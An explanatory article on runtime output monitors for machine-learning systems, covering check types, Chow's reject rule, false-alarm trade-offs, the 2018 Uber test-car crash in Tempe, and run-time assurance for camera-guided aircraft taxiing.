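# Safety monitors that flag inconsistent or out-of-range outputs from AI systems

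## What an output monitor is and how its performance is measured

An output monitor is a component that runs beside an AI model and checks its outputs before anyone relies on them. When an output looks wrong, the monitor raises an alarm, and the surrounding system can block the output, run the model again, switch to a simpler method or hand the case to a person. Engineers have built monitors for road vehicles, aircraft, speech recognition and chatbots. Output monitors are older than modern AI and have several names in the safety literature, including checker, safety kernel, safety bag and guardian agent.

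AI systems need output monitors because checks before release are often not enough. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2025), a survey of monitors for systems that interpret camera and other sensor signals, gives three reasons. First, a neural network learns from examples, so testers have no specification of what it should do with every possible image or sentence, as they would for ordinary software. Second, no test can cover all the conditions the network will meet. Third, the network can attach a high confidence score to a wrong answer.

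### The four parts of a monitor

A monitor computes a score from a signal and compares the score with a threshold. If the score crosses the threshold, a fallback takes over.

Suppose an electricity company lets customers photograph their meters, and a model reads the digits. The signal is the model's reading. To compute the score, the monitor subtracts last month's reading from this one and divides the result by the household's usual monthly consumption. The threshold is 3, so a reading that implies more than three times the usual consumption triggers an alarm. The fallback is to request a second photograph and, if that fails too, to have a clerk look at the picture.

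Suppose the meter stood at 48,210 last month, the household usually uses 300 kilowatt-hours, and the meter now shows 48,530. A correct reading implies 320 kilowatt-hours and a score of about 1.07, so it passes. If the model misreads the first digit as a 9, the implied consumption jumps to 50,320 and the score to about 168, and the customer gets a request for another photograph instead of a bill for 50,320 kilowatt-hours. If the model misreads the final 0 as an 8, the score is only 1.09 and the reading passes. This is a missed failure, a wrong output that the monitor didn't flag. If the household buys an electric car and uses 1,000 kilowatt-hours, the monitor flags a correct reading, which is a false alarm.

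Schotschneider, Pavlitska and Zöllner (2025), in *Runtime Safety Monitoring of Deep Neural Networks for Perception*, sort monitors by whether they read the model's inputs, the values inside its hidden layers, or its outputs. They conclude that no single monitor covers every risk. Input checks work on obvious anomalies, such as a badly degraded image, but are less reliable on subtler ones. Checks on internal values come closer to the cause of an error but often need a lot of computing power. Output checks are simple and need no access to the model's internals, but those that rely on the model's confidence can miss errors it makes with high confidence.

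The fallback gets the least attention of the four parts. Ferreira and colleagues found that most studies of monitoring don't look at what happens after the alarm. The fallback is easy for the electricity company, but for a car it can be the hardest part of the design. Handing control back to a human driver is dangerous when the situation calls for a fast reaction, and emergency braking is not obviously safe on a motorway. The tidiest solution is a simpler controller that can take over, as in run-time assurance, a design that pairs an untrusted component with a trusted backup. Engineers often have no such controller, because a car that depends on a neural network to see pedestrians may have no other way of seeing them. Some errors allow a less drastic fallback. A vision system that cannot decide between "car" and "truck" could report "vehicle", which may be all that the braking software needs.

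### Kinds of check

The simplest family is the range check, which tests whether a value lies within limits fixed in advance. The meter monitor uses one on its score. Range checks also work on values that no person would look at. One monitor in Schotschneider and colleagues' survey, by Henzinger and colleagues, records the lowest and highest value that each neuron in a hidden layer takes during training, then raises an alarm when a new input pushes a neuron outside that range. Range checks take little computation and are easy to explain, but they cannot catch an error that stays inside the limits, like the misread final digit.

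Consistency checks test whether outputs agree with each other, with earlier outputs or with an independent source. A monitor by Kang and colleagues raises an alarm when a detected object keeps appearing and vanishing in successive video frames, since real objects do not do this. Zhou and colleagues compared a network's labelled map of a street scene with distance measurements from a laser scanner. Other designs run several models, or one model several times with small random changes, and treat disagreement as a warning. Ferreira and colleagues, who describe all of these, note that repeated runs take time and power that a vehicle may not have. They also note that a second sensor helps mostly with tasks that involve geometry, so a laser can confirm that something stands in the road but is little help in identifying an animal's species. Two sources can also agree and both be wrong, and more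 computing does not remove this limit.

A third family compares outputs with written rules. Harper and colleagues translated clauses of the official highway code into logical statements that software can test against a vehicle's behaviour. People can read and challenge such rules, which is an advantage, but someone has to write them, usually from scratch for each application.

The last family of monitors learns from data what normal looks like. The simplest version raises an alarm when the model's own confidence is low. Confidence scores have shown promise at detecting unusual inputs, but Ferreira and colleagues report that they seem to perform worse at detecting actual mistakes. Another version trains an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then rebuilds it. An autoencoder rebuilds familiar images well and strange ones badly, so the difference between the original and the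 rebuilt image can serve as an anomaly score. But two networks trained on the same images do not necessarily learn the same things, so the monitored model may still fail on an image that the autoencoder rebuilds well. Researchers therefore distinguish between monitors for inputs outside the stated operating conditions (the operational design domain, or ODD), for inputs unlike the training data (out-of-distribution, or OOD) and for inputs that this particular model gets wrong (out-of-model-scope, or OMS).

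Nobody can currently say which family of monitors works best, because researchers test their monitors in different ways and get conflicting results. In an earlier study, Ferreira and colleagues re-ran several published methods and got unsatisfactory results, despite the good numbers in the original papers.

The monitors described so far judge one output, or a short run of outputs, at a time. Others track statistics over thousands of outputs. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (Naveed, Barnett and colleagues, 2025) reviews 136 studies and industry articles on monitoring models in production, where the common worry is a slow decline in accuracy. Engineers usually get the correct answers late or never, so they track proxies for accuracy, such as data drift (a change in the mix of inputs) and label drift (a change in the mix of the model's predictions).

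In the example of the misread final digit, suppose an update to the camera app makes the model read every final 0 as an 8. Each reading looks plausible, and the threshold of 3 never triggers. Over a month, however, about a fifth of all readings end in 8 instead of a tenth, and none end in 0. A monitor that counts digits would easily detect this change, but only after the company had sent out many slightly wrong bills, and it could not identify which of the readings ending in 8 were wrong. Drift can also occur without any misreadings, as when a cold winter shifts everybody's consumption. The two sorts of monitor therefore complement each other, but only the one that checks individual outputs can stop a particular output before someone acts on it.

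Filters for forbidden content are a separate matter, since they test whether an output is allowed, not whether it is abnormal.

### Where the idea came from

Most of the concepts come from two lines of work that predate the age of neural networks. The earlier one began in 1957, when C. K. Chow, an engineer at the Burroughs Corporation, studied machines that read the magnetic-ink characters on bank cheques. Smudged printing makes some characters ambiguous, and a machine that must always answer will sometimes read a 4 as a 9. Chow let the machine reject a character instead. *Machine Recognition of Patterns* (Agrawala, 1977) reprinted that paper and its 1970 sequel, in which Chow worked out the tradeoff between errors and rejections.

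Chow's rule is short. For each character the machine computes the probability of every possible reading. It accepts the most probable reading if that probability is at least 1 − t, and otherwise rejects. The threshold t comes from costs:

t = (cost of a rejection − cost of a correct reading) / (cost of an error − cost of a correct reading)

If a correct reading costs nothing, a manual inspection costs £1 and an undetected error costs £20, then t is 0.05 and the machine should reject any reading with confidence below 95%. At 95% confidence, the expected cost of accepting a reading is 5% of £20, or £1, the same as the cost of an inspection. Chow proved that no other rule gives fewer rejections for the same error rate.

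Even the best rule must reject many correct answers to remove its last few errors. Chow gives formulas for a machine that separates two equally common classes by a single measurement, where each class follows a bell curve of the same width. If the centres of the curves are two standard deviations apart, the machine gets 15.9% of cases wrong when it rejects none. Setting t to 0.3 rejects 20% of cases and reduces errors to 7.7%. Setting t to 0.1 reduces errors to 1.8% but rejects 52% of cases, and the machine would have classified nearly three quarters of those rejected cases correctly.

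The rule depends on the probabilities being correct. Chow knew that designers rarely have exact probabilities, and suggested comparing the predicted trade-off with the observed one to test the underlying assumptions. Neural networks often fail to meet this condition. A typical classifier outputs numbers that add up to 1 like probabilities, but the number for its chosen answer tends to be too high, so answers rated "95% sure" may be right much less than 95% of the time. A threshold derived from costs then no longer gives the expected error rate.

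The second line of work came from software engineering. Randell and Xu (2025), in *Looking Back on Recovery Blocks and Conversations*, trace it to the 1975 paper "System Structure for Software Fault Tolerance", which introduced the recovery block. Melliar-Smith (1983) explains how a recovery block works in *Development of Software Fault-Tolerance Techniques*, a report for NASA. A programmer writes two or more versions of the same routine and an acceptance test. The computer runs the first version and tests the result. If the result fails, the computer restores everything to its state before the attempt, runs the next version and tests again. If every version fails, the block reports an error to the larger program around it, which may have its own alternatives. The recovery block has all four parts of a monitor, and its fallback is specified in more detail than in many present-day designs.

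The acceptance test does not have to prove that the result is correct. Melliar-Smith's example is a routine that sorts a list of numbers. The test checks that the numbers are in order and that their sum has not changed. It does not check that they are the same numbers, because that would take longer. A faulty routine that receives 4 and 2 and returns 1 and 5 therefore passes, because the output is in order and still adds up to 6. The designer accepts a small risk of missing a failure in exchange for a fast, simple test. Simplicity matters because the test is also software and can contain mistakes.

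In Melliar-Smith's reliability model, recovery blocks reduce errors that arise independently in one version of the routine. They do not reduce common-cause failures, which come from a mistake that all the versions and the test share, for instance because every programmer worked from the same wrong specification. Thorough testing before release tends to remove the independent mistakes first, so shared mistakes may be most of what remains in flight-control software. Melliar-Smith concluded that recovery blocks alone could not meet the reliability requirements for such software.

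### False alarms, missed failures and the threshold

Two rates describe a monitor's performance at a given threshold. The false-alarm rate is the share of correct outputs that the monitor flags, and the miss rate is the share of wrong outputs that it does not flag. Moving the threshold to lower one rate raises the other or, at best, leaves it unchanged.

To illustrate the trade-off, suppose a monitor scores seven outputs, giving higher scores to more suspicious ones. The three wrong outputs score 9, 6 and 3, and the four correct ones score 7, 4, 2 and 1.

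| Alarm if the score is above | Wrong outputs caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1 of 3 | 0 of 4 |
| 5 | 2 of 3 | 1 of 4 |
| 2.5 | 3 of 3 | 2 of 4 |

Which row is best depends on how bad a miss and a false alarm would each be, as in Chow's work.

To compare monitors without picking a threshold, researchers mostly use the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). The curve plots the share of wrong outputs caught against the false-alarm rate for every possible threshold. The area under it is the probability that the monitor gives a randomly chosen wrong output a higher score than a randomly chosen correct one. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. The toy case has twelve possible pairs of a wrong output and a correct one. The 9 is higher than all four correct scores, the 6 is higher than three of them, and the 3 is higher than two, so the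 AUROC is 9/12, or 0.75.

The AUROC is useful, but it averages over many thresholds that nobody would use, while a deployed monitor has only one. Some papers therefore also report the share of errors caught when the monitor accepts 95% of correct outputs, which is easier for an operator to picture.

The share of a monitor's alarms that are real depends on its detection rate, its false-alarm rate and the base rate, meaning how common wrong outputs are. Suppose a model produces 10,000 outputs, of which 100 are wrong, and a monitor catches 90% of the errors with a false-alarm rate of 5%. It raises 90 alarms on wrong outputs and 495 on correct ones (5% of 9,900). Of these 585 alarms, about 15% are real, so the person who handles them will usually find nothing wrong. The monitor also misses 10 errors.

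A monitor's precision is the share of its alarms that are real. It depends on the base rate, which is the share of outputs that are wrong, so the same monitor becomes less precise as the model makes fewer errors. If 1,000 of the 10,000 outputs were wrong instead of 100, the monitor would raise 900 real alarms and 450 false ones, for a precision of 67%. To reach 50% precision at the original base rate of 1%, the designer would have to cut the false-alarm rate from 5% to about 0.9% while still catching the same 90 errors.

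Accuracy is a poor measure here. The monitor in the example classifies 9,495 of the 10,000 outputs correctly, or about 95%, while a monitor that never raises an alarm would classify 9,900 correctly, or 99%.

These calculations also assume agreement on which outputs are wrong. A digit is either right or wrong, but a network that predicts a steering angle is always off by some amount, so somebody has to decide how large an error counts as a failure. Some failures also matter more than others. A car that mistakes a tree for a street lamp will probably drive the same way it would have anyway, whereas missing a pedestrian can be fatal. For this reason, Ferreira and colleagues want researchers to test monitors inside the whole system as well as on stored data. They cite experiments by Haq and colleagues in which simulated driving exposed safety violations that tests on stored data had not found.

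## The 2018 Uber test-car crash: an object whose label kept changing

At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, a self-driving test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo XC90 to which Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had added its own sensors and driving software. The sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, early enough for the car to stop. But the software kept changing the label it gave her, and each time it discarded its record of her movement.

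The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the sequence in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). It found that the probable cause was the failure of the human operator in the driver's seat to watch the road while she streamed a television show on her phone. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment and poor oversight of operators among the contributing factors. The changing labels are only part of the explanation, the part that an output monitor could have caught.

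### The last 5.6 seconds

The software combined data from radars, cameras and a lidar, a laser scanner that measures distances. It classified each object as a vehicle, pedestrian, bicycle or "other", which meant unknown. It predicted each object's path from this label and the object's tracking history, a record of its earlier positions. The label gave the object a likely goal. For example, the software normally predicted that a vehicle in a traffic lane would continue along that lane. The tracking history showed how the object had actually moved.

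When the label changed, the software stopped using the object's earlier positions and predicted its path as if it had just appeared. The software assigned no goal to an object labelled "other", treated it as stationary, and ignored it unless it was directly in the car's path. Pedestrians away from a crosswalk had no preset goal either. The software could still predict a crossing from their speed if it kept labelling them as pedestrians, but it never gave Herzberg that label.

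The table condenses the NTSB's timeline, in which the car is travelling in the right-hand lane at about 45 mph and Herzberg is walking towards that lane from the left.

| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle (from radar) | None |
| 5.2 | Other (from lidar, as are all later labels) | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
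| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches several times between vehicle and other | Stationary after each switch, otherwise along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, on a collision course |

The label changes in the table don't seem to explain the whole failure. The label stayed at "bicycle" from 2.5 to 1.5 seconds before impact, and the software had some tracking history to work with. It still predicted that she would travel along the left lane, as a cyclist there usually would. Assigning her the wrong goal while the label was steady was about as harmful as changing the label.

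The NTSB wrote in its preliminary report that the self-driving system was operating normally and that "there were no faults or diagnostic messages". The software's self-checks could hand control back to the operator after a sensor error or a problem with data recording, but the software treated a change of label as ordinary behaviour.

### Action suppression

At 1.5 seconds before impact, the software planned to steer around the object on the right. By 1.2 seconds the object was fully in the car's path, so that plan no longer worked. The software registered an emergency, which Uber defined as a situation where avoiding a collision would require braking harder than 7 m/s² (about 0.7 g) or changing the braking faster than 5 m/s³.

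When the software detected an emergency, it began "action suppression", a one-second delay in which it held back any planned braking while it checked the hazard and looked for another path. The car travelled about 19 metres during that second. Uber told NTSB that it had added the delay because it was worried that false alarms could make the car manoeuvre violently for no reason. The delay was a crude consistency check over time, since a hazard that is still there after a second is more likely to be real. It also shows the trade-off between false alarms and missed failures.

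Uber relied on the operator to take over during the one-second delay, but the car gave her no signal when the delay began. After the delay, the software would brake as hard as its limits allowed only if that could still prevent the collision. Otherwise it would sound an alert and slow down gently. It was not designed to brake hard just to make an impact less severe.

The alert came 0.2 seconds before the crash. The operator, who had looked up about a second before the collision, took the steering wheel 0.02 seconds before impact. The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph, and the operator braked 0.7 seconds later.

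Removing the delay alone would not have been enough to save her. At the limit of 5 m/s³, braking takes 1.4 seconds to build up to 7 m/s², and only 1.2 seconds were left when the emergency began. Within those limits, a car at 44.7 mph needs about 42 metres to stop, so the software had to start braking roughly 2.3 seconds before impact. A human driver could have braked harder. The NTSB calculated that full braking starting as late as 2.1 seconds before impact would have stopped the car in time. That figure is cautious because it is the time the car takes to stop, and a braking car covers less ground in that time than one travelling at constant speed.

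### Writing a rule for the labels

The label sequence looks suspicious even without knowing what the object was, because vehicles do not turn into bicycles. Kang, Raghavan and colleagues developed a general way to write checks for such inconsistencies, which they presented first in a 2018 workshop paper and then in *Model Assertions for Monitoring and Improving ML Models* (2020). The 2020 paper cites the Tempe crash as an example of the errors it addresses.

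A model assertion is a short function that takes a model's recent inputs and outputs and returns a score, which is zero if it finds nothing wrong. For checks over time, the programmer specifies how to recognise the same object from one moment to the next, which of its properties should stay constant, and a time limit T. By default, an object may appear or disappear at most once within T seconds, so a car that enters the picture, vanishes and enters again within that time breaks the rule.

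Kang and colleagues tried several rules on real data:

- "Flicker" and "appear" look for objects that vanish or show up too briefly. They ran on video of a street at night, with a detector trained on still photographs.
- "Multibox" looks for three vehicles that overlap heavily, which real vehicles cannot do.
- "Agree" projects the objects found by lidar onto the camera image and counts those with no match. It ran on nuScenes, a public collection of driving recordings.

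For each rule, they checked 50 random alarms by hand. The model had made a mistake in 88% of the "appear" alarms, 96% of the "flicker" alarms, 98% of the "agree" alarms and all of the "multibox" alarms. The other "appear" and "flicker" alarms came from errors in matching objects between frames. These results are impressive for functions of at most 60 lines of code, but they measure only precision, not how many mistakes the rules missed.

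The rules also found errors that a confidence threshold would have missed. Kang and colleagues ranked the errors from the street video by the model's confidence and found some at the 94th percentile, so the model was more confident in those wrong boxes than in 94% of all its boxes. For "flicker", where the missing object has no box, they averaged the confidence of the boxes around the gap.

Most of these rules would have been little use in Tempe. The sensors followed Herzberg until the crash, so a rule against vanishing objects had nothing to detect. The relevant rule is about the label:

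*Raise an alarm if the label of one object changes twice in less than a second.*

The first two label changes, at 5.2 and 4.2 seconds before impact, were a full second apart, so they would not have triggered the alarm. The next change, at about 3.8 seconds, came only 0.4 seconds later and would have triggered it. (The NTSB gives a time range for the switching, not the time of each switch, so the alarm might have come slightly later.) The changes at 1.5 and 1.2 seconds would have triggered it again. A stricter rule that allows no changes would have raised the alarm at 5.2 seconds, and one that forbids two changes within two seconds would have raised it at 4.2 seconds.

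Choosing a good threshold is easy once the crash log is public. It is harder to ensure that the monitor treats a relabeled object as the same object. If the monitor takes its list of objects from a tracker that starts a new entry whenever the label changes, every entry has a constant label and the rule never fires. *Open-vocabulary 3D object detection with promptable segmentation* (2026), for example, describes a tracker that extends each track only with detections of the same class, so a change of label can break the track. A monitor for changing labels therefore has to match objects by position, without relying on the label.

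### What the alarm could have changed

An alarm at 3.8 seconds would not have braked the car by itself. Uber would have had to decide what the alarm should trigger, and the obvious options differ a lot in what they could have achieved.

A warning tone would have given the operator 1.7 seconds before the last moment when, by NTSB's calculation, she could have started full braking in time. In those 1.7 seconds, she would have needed to look up from her phone, find Herzberg in the dark and press the pedal. She might have managed it, but with little time to spare. Automatic braking looks much better on paper, because the car was about 72 metres from the point of impact and braking at 3.5 m/s², half of the software's limit, would have stopped it in about 64 metres.

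But a car that brakes this hard whenever a label changes twice would be unpleasant to ride in and possibly dangerous to the traffic behind it. Labels often change for harmless reasons. *Lidar-based Tracking of Traffic Participants with Sensor Nodes in Existing Urban Infrastructure* (2025) reports on roadside scanners whose software labelled objects partly by their size. An object's measured size grew as it came into view, so its label could pass through several classes. The most common label over each object's whole track was still correct for 47 out of 48 objects. The exception was a cyclist riding straight towards the scanner, whom the software labelled as a pedestrian.

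Taking the most common label is also the default correction that Kang and colleagues suggest for inconsistent outputs. It would have failed in Tempe, because the software labelled Herzberg as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, but never as a pedestrian.

Brief gaps in detection can also be harmless. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) describes a scenario with a stopped car ahead, in which the tracker keeps tracking an object through short gaps and drops it only after nine consecutive misses. Another five misses lead to a crash. An alarm at the first miss would usually be unnecessary, but a monitor that waited until the tracker dropped the car would have only five frames left before the crash.

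The software could have become more careful about that one object, a middle course between ignoring the alarm and braking for every change. It could have kept the earlier positions, assumed the object would keep moving the same way, and slowed down if that path crossed the car's. This doesn't require a correct label. In *NTSB report on Über fatal accident in Tempe*, a 2019 post on a mailing list for safety engineers, PBL similarly argued that Uber's design did not allow for a rule that reacts to anything on a collision course, however the software classifies it.

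### What Uber changed

Uber stopped testing on public roads the day after the crash and resumed in December 2018, on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh at no more than 25 mph. By then it had changed the software so that an object kept its tracking history when its label changed, and so that the software could predict that a pedestrian would cross outside a crosswalk.

Uber phased out action suppression as well. The new software braked in an emergency even if braking could only reduce the force of the impact, and the limit on how quickly braking could build up rose from 5 to 20 m/s³. Uber told the NTSB it had seen no increase in false alarms, but that was at 25 mph, when a car has more time to react. The crash happened on a road where Uber tested at up to 45 mph.

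Uber also left Volvo's own emergency braking on. It had been off during the crash because the two sets of radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not prioritize competing commands. Volvo simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movement, assuming that the sensors worked perfectly, and found that its system would have avoided the collision in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three.

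Uber then ran the sensor data from the crash through a September 2018 version of its software. It reported that the new version identified Herzberg as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original time of impact, predicted that she would cross, and began to brake more than 4 seconds before impact. The braking would have started before the alarm from the rule above. But this is Uber's own result, and it can't show how much the saved tracking history contributed. According to NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, the simulated version also contained other changes and labeled her correctly, which would have made a large difference by itself.

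### Monitoring over time in newer vehicles

Checking several moments together has helped less than one might expect from the Tempe log, at least when the monitor has to find objects the model missed entirely. In *TRIM*, Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati (2026) built a monitor that reads statistics from a lidar-based detector's hidden layers over four successive frames, covering 1.5 seconds, to flag any frame in which the detector had missed a road user in the corridor ahead of the car. They tested it on 6,019 frames from nuScenes, 918 of which contained such a miss.

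The AUROC rose from 0.686 with a single frame to 0.704 with four. To catch 95% of the misses, the monitor had to flag 75.9% of the good frames, down from 81.8% for the single-frame version. At that setting, about 18% of its alarms would be real, hardly better than the 15% from flagging frames at random. Even at a threshold that catches only half of the misses, about 27% of the alarms would be real. The detector's own confidence did worse than chance, with an AUROC of 0.436, probably because frames with missed objects tend to be crowded and so also contain easily detected objects.

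These figures are much worse than the 88 to 100% precision that Kang and colleagues reported, but the tasks are different. A rule against flickering only has to detect one conspicuous pattern. Yatbaz and colleagues tried to catch nearly every miss, including objects that the detector may not have picked up in any frame. They describe their monitor as an additional signal that takes little computation, not as a safety mechanism in its own right.

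Trackers do not reliably make up for missed detections either. *PaniCar* (2025) found that a camera-based detector lost an emergency vehicle when the vehicle's lights were flashing. Adding any of three common trackers did not make up for the loss, because trackers link detections and had too few to link.

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, is investigating Tesla's driver-assistance software, FSD. Tesla's cars have a system that should detect when glare, dust or similar conditions impair the cameras, and alert the driver. In the crashes that NHTSA (2026) reviewed, this system did not detect common conditions that impaired visibility, or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. Tesla's responses revealed further crashes of this kind, and in each of them FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. Tesla has since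 updated the system, but NHTSA reports that, by Tesla's own analysis, the update might have affected only three of the nine incidents the agency had identified. In a letter dated 2 July, *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), NHTSA told Tesla that it had upgraded the investigation to an engineering analysis and asked for more data.

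## An aircraft that taxis by camera: independent monitors and a safe fallback

An aircraft taxiing along a runway is easier to monitor than a car in traffic because it can measure its position in several ways without a neural network and can usually stop safely. *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Cofer, 2020) describes a demonstration that uses both advantages. A neural network estimates from camera images how far the aircraft is from the centreline, and a controller steers by that estimate. Conventional software checks the aircraft's position by other means and can slow or stop the aircraft.

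Collins Aerospace, the avionics company where Cofer works, developed the safety technology with two universities and a research institute. DARPA, the US military's research agency, supported the work. The team added the technology to Deep Taxi, an experimental taxiing system from Boeing.

The network needed a monitor because of aviation rules. Under DO-178C, the usual standard for airborne software, developers must show that their code meets its requirements and does nothing else. They cannot do this for a neural network, because no line of its code corresponds to a requirement such as "follow the centreline". Cofer accepts that the network may behave unexpectedly and tries to stop this from affecting safety.

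### Three position estimates and a confidence check

Three of the monitors estimate the cross-track error, which is the aircraft's sideways distance from the centreline:

- The GPS monitor adds up velocity measurements from satellite positioning. It is the preferred source.
- The computer-vision monitor finds the painted line with conventional edge and pattern detection. It takes over if GPS is unavailable or has the larger error.
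- The inertial monitor adds up measurements of acceleration. The system relies on it only when neither of the others is available.

Adding up measurements also adds up their errors. If the GPS velocity is wrong by a constant 0.05 m/s sideways, the position is wrong by 3 metres after a minute. The inertial monitor adds up twice, from acceleration to velocity and from velocity to position, so a constant acceleration error of 0.01 m/s² grows to a position error of 18 metres in the same time. The GPS and inertial monitors therefore both need a good starting point. The computer-vision monitor resets the GPS position, and the inertial monitor starts from the better of the other two estimates.

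A selector then picks the estimate with the smallest uncertainty rather than averaging the estimates. Suppose GPS puts the aircraft 2 metres from the line, give or take 0.5 metres, and computer vision puts it at 3 metres, give or take 1.5. The selector uses the GPS figure. If the GPS uncertainty grows to 2 metres, the selector switches to computer vision.

Averaging would gain little. Weighting each estimate by its precision would give 2.1 metres with an uncertainty of 0.47, almost the same as GPS alone. Selection also keeps the logic simple, which matters because Cofer's team generated the selector from a formal specification, along with a proof that it meets that specification. But the proof cannot guarantee that the uncertainties are realistic. If a GPS receiver were wrong by 5 metres but reported an uncertainty of half a metre, the selector would still choose it, even if computer vision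 disagreed sharply.

The fourth monitor checks whether the current camera image resembles the network's training data. Cofer uses this confidence check to let the aircraft recover after it has slowed or stopped. This limited use is sensible because resemblance to the training data is only weak evidence that the network's output is correct.

### Choosing NORMAL, SLOW or HALT

A component called the contingency manager turns the selected estimate into one of three commands. It bases the command on where the aircraft is now and where it would stop if it braked, which it predicts from data on the brakes and the runway. Near the centreline, the command is NORMAL and the network steers. The command changes to SLOW farther out and to HALT farther still. A predicted stopping point too far from the centreline can also trigger SLOW or HALT.

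Without SLOW, the designer would have to choose between stopping often and risking the aircraft going off the edge of the runway. Cofer's requirements include avoiding unnecessary stops. Slowing down shortens the stopping distance and allows more time for the network's estimate to improve and the monitors' results to become more certain.

As an example with invented numbers, suppose the aircraft must stay within 10 metres of the centreline, the selected estimate may be off by 1.5 metres, and the aircraft is pointing 5 degrees away from the line and brakes at 1 m/s².

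| Speed | Stopping distance | Sideways drift while stopping | Latest estimated offset for HALT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m/s | 50 m | 4.4 m | 10 − 1.5 − 4.4 = 4.1 m |
| 5 m/s | 12.5 m | 1.1 m | 10 − 1.5 − 1.1 = 7.4 m |

If the estimated offset is 3.5 metres and growing, an aircraft at full speed reaches 4.1 metres in 0.7 seconds and has to stop. If it starts slowing to 5 m/s at once, it can continue for 6.5 seconds before it has to stop, or almost 9 seconds if the uncertainty shrinks from 1.5 metres to 0.5 in the meantime. If a shadow has briefly disrupted the network's estimates, they may well recover by then, and a false alarm only slows taxiing for a few seconds.

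### Networks trained badly on purpose

To create faults, the team trained networks on too narrow a range of images. One network trained only on morning images had to steer at 4 p.m., and another trained only on afternoon images had to steer at noon. The monitors intervened in both cases and kept the aircraft safe. In the noon test, the predicted offset triggered the SLOW and HALT commands, so the system acted on where the aircraft was heading as well as its current position.

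This is good evidence that the architecture can contain the errors of a badly wrong network when the monitors are right. It is much weaker evidence about the harder cases. Estimating a useful false-alarm rate would require many runs with a competent network, and estimating a miss rate would require faults that also affect the monitors.

Such faults are plausible because the monitors depend on each other. If the computer-vision monitor mistook another painted line for the centreline, it could pass the error to the GPS monitor when resetting the GPS position, and the error could also reach the inertial monitor. The computer-vision monitor and the network also both rely on camera images, so low sun or a dirty lens might cause errors in both.

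Cofer also asks whether engineers can build a monitor and a backup that are easier to verify than the network. For taxiing they can, because adding up velocities and applying the brakes are well-understood tasks.

### From Simplex to an aviation standard

Cofer's design is an example of run-time assurance. In *ASTM F3269* (2021), Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues trace the idea to a 1998 paper by Seto and colleagues, which proposed the name "Simplex architecture", and to Lui Sha's 2001 paper "Using Simplicity to Control Complexity". In a Simplex system, a complex controller operates as long as it works properly, with a simple, reliable controller as a backup.

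Sha illustrates the principle with sorting. A system can accept any new sorting program, or even a person sorting by hand, and still always deliver a correctly sorted list if it has a reliable check on the result and a simple backup such as BubbleSort, which is slow but easy to prove correct. The worst the new program can do is waste time. This resembles the recovery block of the 1970s, but Sha's guarantee requires a check that catches every error, while Melliar-Smith knowingly accepted a sorting test that let some wrong lists through.

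A computer can discard a badly sorted list and start again from the original, but once an aircraft has left the runway, it cannot undo the error. The monitor therefore has to trigger the backup while the backup can still succeed, so the threshold for triggering it depends on what the backup can do. In the taxiing example, better brakes would allow a later HALT even if the monitors were no more accurate.

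Research funded by the US Air Force extended Simplex to several monitors and several recovery actions. In 2017 the standards body ASTM International published the approach as F3269, on which Cofer based the taxiing demonstration. The current edition is *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021).

The standard uses two boundaries. The outer one marks the limit of safe behaviour, and crossing it counts as a failure of the whole arrangement. The inner one is the trigger threshold, where the backup takes over. In the example above, the outer boundary is 10 metres from the centreline and the threshold for HALT is 4.1 or 7.4 metres, depending on speed. The gap between the boundaries must leave enough room for the monitor to detect the problem, select a backup and switch to it, and for the backup to take effect.

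ASTM sets requirements for each part:

| Part | Main requirements |
|---|---|
| Input manager | Check that data lie within valid ranges and are consistent with each other |
| Safety monitor | Watch continuously, detect behaviour that will lead out of the safe state, and select one source of commands |
| Switch | Obey only the monitor, and pass on commands from exactly one source at all times |
| Backup ("recovery function") | Use only trusted data, have commands ready when selected, and keep the system inside the outer boundary |

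The input manager's checks can be very simple. A compass heading stored as a 32-bit number could take values in the billions, so a range check rejects anything outside 0 to 360 degrees. The designer must also prevent harmful jolts during switching, because a sudden change of steering command could upset the aircraft.

Another requirement concerns coverage, the set of conditions in which the protection works:

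coverage = (conditions that at least one monitor handles) ∩ (conditions that at least one backup handles)

The symbol ∩ means that both must hold. Suppose the monitors work on wet and dry runways, but the designer has shown that the brakes can stop the aircraft in time only on dry ones. The coverage then includes only dry runways, and the designer must keep the system out of all other conditions, even if the network performs well in them.

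The standard makes the network easier to approve, but it shifts much of the assurance work to the monitor. Nagarajan and colleagues explain that the trusted parts must meet the assurance level that the untrusted function would have needed. If a steering error could be catastrophic, engineers must develop the monitor, the switch and the backup to the highest level. They may then be able to update the network later with little recertification.

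ASTM is less strict about false alarms. It recommends but does not require that designers set an acceptable false-alarm rate and avoid "chattering", rapid switching between the network and the backup, and the standard gives no number. It also advises against using run-time assurance to make up for a poorly designed main function.

One of the standard's examples shows why the number is hard to set in general. US Air Force F-16 fighters carry a system that prevents them from flying into the ground, and in this case the untrusted component is the pilot. As the standard describes it, such a system predicts one or more escape paths, compares them with a map of the terrain, and takes control only when impact is imminent. Pilots regard it as a nuisance that hinders the mission if it steps in too early, but if it waits too long, a small error in the map or the prediction could be fatal.

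Researchers have since applied the approach to other aircraft. Ancel (2024) describes NASA flight tests of drones in which run-time assurance operated independently of an unassured autopilot, and *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System* (2025) applies run-time assurance to landing by camera.

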